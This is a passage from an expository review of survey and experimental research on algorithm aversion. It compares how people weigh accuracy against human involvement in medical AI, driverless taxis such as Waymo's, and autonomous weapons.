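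The Danish survey and the one by Bracic and colleagues fit the same pattern, in which people insist that a machine be at least as good as a doctor and, beyond that point, care more about having a human involved than about further accuracy. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, which seems to contradict the Danish result, but much of the effect of performance came from people avoiding an AI that was worse than an ordinary doctor. Improving the AI from general practitioner level to better than a specialist added only 32.5 − 19.1 = 13.4 points, less than the presence of a clinician.

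The American survey, however, covered a clinician's presence, not who made the final decision. A clinician in the room can examine the patient, answer questions and offer reassurance without making the diagnosis. Every visit also involved AI, so respondents could not choose to see only a doctor.

### Explanation and accuracy

Patients may want a doctor to be responsible because they think they can understand how doctors reach decisions. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge) found in five experiments with 2,699 participants that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box, and partly because they overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions. If the preference for a doctor depends partly on this overestimate, learning how little they know about their doctor's reasoning might weaken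 it, even if the machine stayed the same.

The Danish respondents gave explanation about four times as much weight as performance, but people choose differently when they have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that people consider it important for an AI to be explainable, whether it makes decisions or only advises a human, and at accuracy levels from 60% to 90%. They then gave a representative US sample of 1,344 people a slider running from a completely accurate but unexplainable AI to a completely explainable but inaccurate one. The average answer leaned toward accuracy.

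The slider's range helps to explain why the results differ from Denmark's. It included an AI that was "not at all accurate", whose explanations would be of little use, whereas Danish respondents who chose a better explanation still got a system as good as a doctor. Only one of the five situations Nussberger and colleagues used, vaccine allocation, was medical.

People who had longer to think also favored accuracy, at least in medicine. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer and colleagues held two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in the two medical scenarios, but not in the two from other fields. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, between 86% and 92% chose accuracy in the medical scenarios, although dermatology patients in a conjoint survey by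 Haggenmüller and colleagues gave explanation slightly more weight (26.6%, against 20.6% for accuracy).

People always chose between one AI and another, so these results don't measure how much extra value they place on human authority. But the results make it less likely that people want a responsible doctor only to get explanations. If they did, they should have been about as reluctant to give up an explanation as to give up the doctor.

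### When more is at stake

If people place a fixed premium on having a human decide, that premium should matter less in more serious decisions. Suppose having a human decide is worth $10 to someone. If a correct decision is worth $100 to her, she would give up 10 percentage points of accuracy to have a human make it. If it is worth $10,000, she would give up only 0.1 percentage points.

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse. The researchers asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that offered a service, and to choose either an algorithm or a human expert to carry it out. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. A student whose choice succeeded earned 4 euros, so picking the expert cost 40 cents on average. Each student considered only one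 of the six services below.

| Service | Average seriousness (0 to 10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

For the three most serious services, 51% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 71% for the other three. For each additional point in a student's rating of a service's seriousness, the probability of choosing the algorithm fell by about 4 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people reject the better option most often where mistakes do the most harm.

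The students had little reason to doubt the odds, because they drew a card to find out whether the service had succeeded. The deck had seven winning cards in ten if they had chosen the algorithm and six in ten if they had chosen the expert. So 11 of the 24 students who considered MRI scans apparently accepted a chance of success 10 percentage points lower to have doctors read them.

However, they may have been responding to the story instead of the cards. A student who thought real doctors read scans better than software could express that view at an average cost of 40 cents, without harming any patient. The payment was the same for every service, so the differences in stakes were imaginary. Each group had no more than 25 students, and the services differed in more than their stakes. Weather forecasters, for example, already rely heavily on computers, while self-driving cars are less established.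 When Filiz and colleagues compared services where automation is already common with the others, the difference was close to statistically significant, so greater doubt about unfamiliar machines may explain part of the result.

In Nussberger and colleagues' experiments, higher stakes made people slightly more willing to sacrifice explanation for accuracy. If both findings hold, people want more accuracy from a machine as a decision becomes more serious, but they also become more likely to reject an accurate machine in favor of a human. This could be because people trust claims about a machine's accuracy less when a mistake would be terrible, or because the value they place on a human decision-maker grows faster than the value they place on getting the decision right.

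The Danish survey gives little support to either possibility. Disease severity had an importance of only 1.5%, the lowest of any feature. This is a weak test, though, because respondents chose between a system used only for mild diseases and one used for both mild and severe diseases. They did not have to imagine being seriously ill themselves.

### Better care that keeps the doctor

Patients can sometimes have both a more accurate machine and a responsible doctor. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard practice or screening in which an AI helped radiologists detect cancer. The AI also decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan,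 according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports no increase in false alarms. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports slightly fewer cancers found between screenings with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), though that difference could be due to chance.

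A woman who welcomes this kind of screening gives up neither accuracy nor a human reader, so her choice doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, she would give up to keep a human reader. The trial also did not test the AI without radiologists, so it cannot show whether keeping them improves or reduces accuracy.

The same problem affects surveys that find patients view medical AI favorably. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) reports that 62.0% of 12,652 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to assist with diagnosis. Support was 80% among patients who called themselves AI experts and 46% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. Knowledge might reduce doubt, or people who like AI might learn more about it. The question was about AI that assists, so a patient could say yes and still insist that a doctor decide.

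Involving a doctor does not always remove people's doubts, however. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2,280 participants read identical medical advice and were told that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. They rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. People therefore seem to have wanted more than a human in charge. The lower reliability ratings suggest that they also thought the AI made the advice worse, or suspected that a doctor who used one was paying less attention.

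Where doctors are scarce, patients who insist on seeing one may wait a long time for a diagnosis or go undiagnosed. Bracic and colleagues point out that the FDA has cleared an AI system that a technician can use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a doctor's judgment. The system could help patients who have difficulty getting an appointment with an eye specialist.

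## Self-driving cars and how safe people require them to be

Patients do not normally read their own scans, but many adults drive themselves every day. Someone who switches to a self-driving car gives up decisions she used to make, so she could be reluctant because she wants to keep control. A taxi passenger already leaves the driving to someone else. If she requires a driverless taxi to have a better safety record than a human driver, she may doubt the machine or value having a person at the wheel.

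### Four to five times as safe

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) measured how much safety people require without asking anyone to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the researchers surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half, chosen at random, judged the risks of traffic with human drivers, and the others judged those of traffic with self-driving vehicles. Participants rated each of a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

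Fewer people accept a risk as it grows. In this survey, the share who accepted it fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the risk became ten times larger. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and found the risk that a given share of the group would accept. They then calculated

required safety ratio = acceptable risk with human drivers / acceptable risk with self-driving vehicles.

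Liu, Wang and Vincent found in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that half of their Chinese participants would accept a yearly risk of death of 2.1 in a million from human drivers, but only 0.5 in a million from self-driving vehicles, a ratio of 4.2. The average ratio over several levels of acceptance was 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea, where the researchers repeated the survey with 549 people. The gap was smaller for injuries, with ratios of 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

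The ratios are more informative than the risks themselves. Half of the Chinese participants would accept a risk of 2.1 in a million from human drivers, which is about a ninetieth of China's estimated death rate on the roads. They live with the higher risk anyway, so their answers are weak evidence of the risks they would refuse in practice, whether from people or machines. The ratios have a weakness too, because the group that judged self-driving vehicles also read that these would provide daily transport in the future. People tend to accept less risk from any new technology, which may explain some of the difference. It would have been fairer to compare self-driving vehicles with an unfamiliar vehicle driven by a human.

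In follow-up experiments, Liu and colleagues told students that a taxi was as safe as human drivers are on average. Some students read that a person drove the taxi, and others read that it drove itself. The table shows the South Korean students' average answers on a scale from 1 (very low) to 10 (very high). The last column comes from another 120 students, who read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver.

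| | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Fear | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

The students trusted the car's driving less than the human's even when the car was equally safe, which suggests that they did not fully believe the safety figure. That disbelief alone could make them ask for a much safer car. When students read that the car was five times as safe, their trust and willingness to ride no longer differed significantly from those for the human driver.

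Fear is harder to interpret, because a passenger may be afraid because she expects a crash or because nobody is at the wheel. Fear accounted for about three quarters of the gap in willingness to ride between equally safe self-driving and human-driven taxis. Even when the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, people feared it much more than the one with a human driver. Whatever the reason for the fear, most of the reluctance to ride seems to disappear once the car is safe enough.

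### Drivers who think they are better than average

Someone who thinks she drives better than average may reject a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver. Suppose the average driver has 4 crashes per million miles, and a woman believes she has only 2. A self-driving car with 3 crashes per million miles is 25% safer than the average driver, but to her it seems 50% more dangerous than driving herself. The car would seem safer to her only if it had fewer than 2. If she is really an average driver, she has turned down a car that would have prevented a quarter of her crashes, and she did so because she overrated her driving, not because she valued keeping control.

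Her opinion of her own driving should matter less when she takes a taxi. If she thinks the taxi driver is average, she should prefer the car with 3 crashes to the driver with 4.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that Americans rate themselves as much safer than the median driver. In a survey of 1,745 people, the typical (median) respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did. In another survey, of 896 people, the typical respondent thought she was safer than 76% of drivers. Most drivers could be right that they crash less than average, because a few very bad drivers can cause many of the crashes, but no more than half can be safer than the median driver.

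In both surveys, respondents also stated how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car, and the rest about a car driven by a person. Only 11% of respondents in the larger survey said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

People who thought they drove more safely than a given standard were less likely to accept a self-driving car that only met it. In the smaller survey, their odds of accepting the car (the number who accept for each one who refuses) were a little over half those of other respondents, and their odds of accepting a human driver at the same standard were about 14% to 20% of those of other respondents. People's opinions of their own driving therefore predicted what they required of a human driver better than what they required of a machine, although the larger survey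 did not show this difference clearly.

Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct people's opinion of their own driving. In an experiment with 1,925 participants, half first learned that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. This group placed themselves at about the 61st percentile for safety on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also required less safety from a human driver, but the level they required from a self-driving car was not significantly lower.

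Participants in this experiment wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers on average, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. We can divide the amount by which the second figure exceeds the median driver's 50% into two parts:

79 − 50 = (68 − 50) + (79 − 68) = 18 + 11 percentile points.

The 18 points apply to any driver, and people's inflated opinion of their own driving could explain some or all of them, but it cannot easily explain the 11 points they added for the machine. Inflated self-opinion therefore accounts for at most about three fifths of the demand on self-driving cars. The share is probably smaller, since correcting people's opinion of their driving hardly changed that demand, though a stronger correction might have had more effect.

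A desire to control the car themselves cannot easily explain the 11 points either, because participants would have been passengers in both cases. They may have valued a human driver, doubted that the car was as safe as the question stated, or disliked the idea of a safety technology causing harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Neither option involved a human decision-maker, so this kind of dislike can make people reject the safer option without any preference for human authority.

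Not everyone held self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. In the smaller survey, nineteen respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it were among the worst drivers in the country, while only one said they would ride with a human driver that bad.

### The record of driverless taxis

Few of these respondents could have hired a driverless car, so most were judging an imagined one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has offered driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix since 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety record is now long enough to compare with the level of safety people said they wanted.

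*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage records. All the researchers work for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own comparison a year later, and Waymo publishes regular updates.

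| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, of Waymo | 56.7 million | 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 68% fewer that a person would normally report to the police; 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths; 82% fewer with injuries |

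The figure for Kusano and colleagues comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Crash rates are hard to compare because people report only about half of all crashes, while companies with self-driving cars must report even small ones. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) therefore counted only the company-reported crashes that researchers judged an ordinary person would have reported, which left 64 by driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The institute had to rely on the mileage that Waymo chose to disclose.

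Waymo adjusts its benchmark for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and excludes freeways. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the taxis' safety advantage over a sober, alert driver is probably smaller than their advantage over the average driver.

Even so, the cars appear to meet much of what people asked for. With 81% or 82% fewer injury crashes, they are 5 to 6 times as safe by that measure. Chinese and South Korean participants required ratios of only 2.4 and 4.0 for injuries. Deaths are too rare to support an equally firm conclusion about fatal crashes. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that it would take billions of miles of driving to show how safe self-driving cars are compared with human drivers.

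Waymo's cars also compare well with people's inflated estimates of their own driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the IIHS rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Someone who believes she crashes half as often as average would put her own rate at 2.03. The typical American in the larger survey, who thought her way of driving would eliminate 66% of accidents, would put hers at about 1.38, which Waymo's cars have roughly matched. If people mainly object that they drive better themselves, this record should persuade many of them, provided they know about it and believe it.

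### Fear of self-driving cars since 2017

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly surveys Americans about whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that 78% said yes in early 2017, the same as a year before. By October the figure was 63%. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a fatal crash involving Tesla's driving technology also drew wide coverage. *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reports that 73% were afraid in AAA's next survey, in April.

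The timing suggests that the crashes raised fear by as much as 10 points, though a national survey has no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about them. Participants in the forecasting experiments also lost confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes, but they saw its successes too, whereas the public heard very little about uneventful trips. Some loss of confidence was still reasonable, because self-driving cars had driven relatively few miles by then, so one death was serious evidence against them.

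The fear lasted for at least a year. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) puts the share of drivers who were afraid at more than 70% in the 2019 survey. By 2021 it had fallen to 54%, so any effect the crashes had was temporary. Teslarati reports that the share was 55% in 2022, rose to 68% in 2023 and was 66% in 2024. AAA again linked the rise to widely reported crashes, but with only one survey a year, it is hard to separate their effect from that of other changes.

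Some of those crashes may not have involved driverless cars. In the 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. These systems require a human to watch the road and be ready to take over. People who confuse the two technologies may blame driverless taxis for crashes that happened under a human's supervision.

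F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that the figure was 61% in January 2025, down from 66%. Kelley Blue Book gives the survey's margin of error as 4.4 points, so the fall could be chance. It also reports that 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a driverless taxi.

Fear of self-driving cars was higher in 2024 than in 2021, although IIHS found that Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers over those years. Few people had much reason to change their minds, because the largest safety comparisons appeared only in 2025 and 2026 and most Americans lived nowhere near Waymo's taxis. The rise in fear therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about safety records.

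People's reactions also depend on the vehicle. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that American drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with driverless taxis and private cars. If drivers generally wanted a human at the controls, they should have become less comfortable with the trains as well. At every level of automation, respondents' most common concern was about performance, namely that the vehicle would malfunction.

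Later in 2026, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars. Many people elsewhere remain uneasy about them. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

### Riders and everyone else

*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. About 72% of those who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not.

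People who already like the idea of self-driving cars are more likely to book a ride, so riders' favorable views don't show that riding changed their minds. Only about 7% of the adults in the survey had ridden in a self-driving car (Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure). The share was 12.8% among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those aged 65 and over. Riders also tended to have more education and higher incomes, and both traits were associated with being more comfortable with the cars in general.

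Self-selection could produce the entire gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. In a group of 1,000 adults with the survey's proportions, about 70 have ridden in a self-driving car, and 50 of those are comfortable with the cars. Of the 930 who have not ridden, about 195 are comfortable. If no ride changed anyone's mind, then 50 of the 245 comfortable people (20%) chose to ride, compared with 20 of the 755 others (3%). Comfortable people would then have been about seven or eight times as likely to try a ride, which is quite plausible.

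To find out whether the taxis change opinions, researchers would have to survey a city before the service arrived and again afterward, ideally with the same residents. They would also need to survey a similar city without the service, because opinions may be changing everywhere. If the share of comfortable residents rose from 25% to 40% in the city with taxis and from 25% to 30% in the other, the taxis would account for about 10 of the 15 percentage points. The survey would include residents whether or not they had ridden, so the result would not depend on who chose to ride and would reflect any effect on people who had only seen the cars in traffic.

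Local polls offer only partial evidence on whether living near driverless taxis leads people to trust them. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, more than two years after Waymo's service began there. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi service, and most doubted that such services were safe. Years of having the taxis nearby had evidently not reassured most residents, but without a survey from before the launch, we cannot tell whether they had been even more doubtful then. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that a June 2026 poll in Texas, where Waymo operates in Austin, found support for the idea of self-driving vehicles. But the poll was statewide, so it combines people who see the taxis every day with people who have never seen one.

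The number of rides is better evidence of what some people will accept. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. Many of these passengers could have taken a taxi with a human driver, so they saw advantages in the driverless car that outweighed any preference for a human. Those advantages may have included privacy or novelty as well as safety. Rides also grew partly because Waymo added cars and cities, and ride counts don't measure the views of people who stayed away.

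In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three quarters of Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. People who had ridden in one were just as likely to want this as people who hadn't, even though riders were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable. Experience may reduce people's doubts, but it doesn't seem to reduce their wish for control.

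The question described a car that was already failing, when wanting to intervene is ordinary prudence, so the apparent preference for being in control may still depend on doubt about the car. Passengers also ride in driverless taxis without being able to take the wheel, so their wish for control is not strong enough to stop them from riding. However, they give up control for only one trip at a time and can choose a human driver for the next.

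Three quarters of Americans also think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and again riders are as likely to agree as everyone else. A passenger can decide whether to get into a driverless taxi, but she also shares the streets with taxis that other people have hired. Even if she trusts their driving completely, she may want her city to decide where they can operate.

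## Autonomous weapons and whether accuracy changes opposition

An autonomous weapon kills people when it works as intended, whereas a self-driving car kills people only when something goes wrong, so a better car should mean fewer deaths. Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Israel's Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radar and dives into it, and the people who launched it can't stop it once it has found a target. A remote-controlled drone may steer or land itself, but it isn't an autonomous weapon because a human pilot chooses what it hits.

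If people oppose autonomous weapons because they expect them to mistake civilians for fighters, a record of accuracy should win them over. But people who object to a machine choosing whom to kill would reject even a weapon that never hit a civilian.

### Opposition in the polls

Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons, while 21% supported it. Ipsos ran the survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Opposition was also 61% in a similar survey in 2018.

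Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports why people oppose the weapons. Of the opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they could fail technically. Many people evidently gave more than one reason, and the answers do not show which objections would remain if the weapons worked well.

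A newer international survey found more acceptance. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 to rate the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. A defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention received the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The two surveys do not show that opposition has fallen, because the newer one described a system for defense, which sounds more acceptable than autonomous weapons in general.

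Americans still seem reluctant to deploy such weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults in which 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21% favored deployment. A month later, three quarters of Americans supported limits on military AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That poll is harder to interpret because it asked about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in one question.

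### Opposition when the weapons are useful

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, tested whether people would accept autonomous weapons that had military advantages. Some of his American respondents read that the weapons would protect US troops, and some that they were more effective than the alternatives. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Among respondents who received no such information, 48% opposed the weapons and 38% supported them.

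Opposition can also weaken when a rival is developing AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed if another country seemed to be working on them. Jungherr and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous may not want their own country to be without it.

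Horowitz's result matters for international law because opponents of the weapons often appeal to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, since opinion depends so much on context. Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed the weapons, disagreed in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She objected that Horowitz had described possible benefits but no possible harms, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She also argued that people can accept the weapons for practical reasons and still object to them morally.

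Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had not described them as worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without that information. Offering people a benefit for giving up the human decision is a reasonable way to measure how much they value it, but Carpenter is right that those who accept may still object.

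Protecting troops is also an imperfect test, because weapons can protect troops without being autonomous. A remote-controlled drone, for example, keeps its pilot out of danger.

### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, compared two drones that differed mainly in whether a person or a computer program chose the target. They asked 999 American adults to imagine that their country had joined a UN-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can send either drone. A human pilot controls one and decides what its missile hits. A computer program makes that decision for the other, without further human input once someone has activated it. Both keep the UN troops safe, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

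Each participant read one of five versions of the story, assigned at random. The control version gave no error rates. In the others, participants read that data from past operations showed either that the drones had an equal risk of misidentifying civilians or that the remote-controlled drone had a greater risk. One of the equal-risk versions added that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. Participants then said which drone the commander should use.

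Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues report the differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds in the control group were 7 / 93 = 0.075. The odds in the group with equal risks were 2.011 times as high, or 0.151, which corresponds to 0.151 / 1.151 = 13% of people. The same calculation gives the other approximate percentages in the table.

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Odds compared with the row above | Chose the autonomous drone |
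|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.011 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.241 | about 66% |

When the stated risks were equal, nearly nine in ten people wanted the human pilot. When the machine was modestly more accurate, about half of the participants switched to it. A larger advantage increased support for the machine by only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance, and roughly a third still chose the pilot. That is close to the 28% who did not choose the more successful machine in Bigman and Gray's surgery study.

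If premiums varied smoothly from small to large, the bigger advantage should have persuaded many more people. Instead, most participants seem to have had either a small premium or one too large for the experiment to measure. Alternatively, many may have picked the drone with the lower error rate without paying much attention to the size of the gap or deciding how many civilian lives a human decision is worth.

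Two features of the experiment may have inflated apparent support for the autonomous drone. Participants who wanted neither drone still had to pick one, so some of the 61% may oppose autonomous weapons and have picked the option they disliked less. Everyone also read that civilians might die by mistake, which probably drew attention to accuracy.

Accuracy also seems to affect support outside the United States. In a later experiment, the same researchers and Anja Dahlmann studied people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Support was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

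### What people believed about errors

Rosendorf and colleagues gave the control version of the story to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate each drone's risk of misidentifying its targets. The average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who expected fewer errors from the autonomous drone were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled one.

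These estimates allow a rough check on how much of the original preference came from doubt. In this survey, each percentage point by which a person's estimates shifted in the autonomous drone's favor went with odds of choosing it that were 1.036 times as high. Closing the average gap of 18 points would therefore multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or about 1.9. That is close to the doubling in the main experiment when participants read that the risks were equal. (The doubling itself is uncertain, since it was not robust when the researchers excluded people who misremembered the stated risk.)

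Expecting more errors from the machine explains why 7% chose it rather than 13%, but it doesn't explain why the other 87% preferred the pilot when the stated risks were equal. They may have valued a human decision, at least enough to break a tie, or they may have remembered the stated risks without believing them.

### Why people chose the pilot

Each participant saw only one version of the story, so the experiment cannot show which people would have switched drones given the chance. The best evidence of their reasons comes from the control group, whose members explained their choices in their own words.

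Most of those who chose the remote-controlled drone were worried about mistakes, so a record of fewer mistakes by autonomous drones should persuade them. One wrote, "I don't believe AI is advanced enough to properly distinguish between targets yet." Others thought that a trained person would be better at telling civilians from insurgents, or that the autonomous drone might do something unexpected.

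Some participants gave reasons that accuracy would not address. One wrote that if a drone is going to kill people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Several mentioned compassion. People may want compassion either because it improves decisions or for its own sake, as with the capacity to feel in Bigman and Gray's studies.

Carpenter had also asked people to explain their answers, and those who opposed autonomous weapons tended to cite moral principles alongside practical fears. The wording of the questions may account for much of the difference between the two studies' findings. Carpenter asked how people felt about the weapons in general, whereas Rosendorf and colleagues described a particular strike on a village where civilians might die.

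People who oppose autonomous weapons on moral grounds may still change their minds if the weapons become more accurate. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, classify attitudes by whether people hold them as moral convictions and by whether they concern the weapon's nature or its results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who believes it is wrong to endanger civilians may therefore oppose autonomous weapons today but feel morally bound to support them if they become safer than human pilots.

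### The dignity objection

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, 2026). Anthropic argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough, an objection that better technology could answer. It accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense.

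The dignity objection holds that killing people with a machine that cannot grasp what killing means wrongs them, however reliable the machine is. A soldier can recognize his target as a person and decide not to shoot, whereas a machine only checks whether the target matches a description, so its victim has nobody to ask for mercy. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) quotes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as warning that remote weapons can reduce people "to data points".

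According to this objection, the wrong lies in how the machine decides to kill, so greater accuracy would not remove it. Suppose a human pilot kills ten insurgents and two civilians, while an autonomous drone would kill the same ten insurgents and no civilians. On this view, the drone still wrongs all ten insurgents, even if the pilot would be entitled to kill them.

Critics reply that it may not matter to the victim who or what kills him, and that human soldiers often fail to show the respect that objectors demand of machines. Others think that fewer mistaken killings outweigh any loss of dignity. This last reply can be right even if the objection is sound, because it requires only that sparing the two civilians matters more than how the ten insurgents died. A person who thinks it is never permissible to let a machine kill would reject the trade no matter how many civilians that would spare.

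### Dignity, errors and responsibility compared

Rosendorf and colleagues contacted their participants again a month later to see whether concern for dignity had affected their choices, and 836 responded. These participants rated how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged whether a machine that carried out executions would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than a human executioner would. The researchers averaged each person's three answers into a score.

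People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, although the link was not robust when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population. Agreeing with one of the three statements is close to opposing autonomous weapons, so a stronger link would have been unsurprising. The link was no longer statistically significant in the groups where the autonomous drone was safer, so the third of participants in those groups who kept the pilot do not seem to have been mainly people with strong views about dignity.

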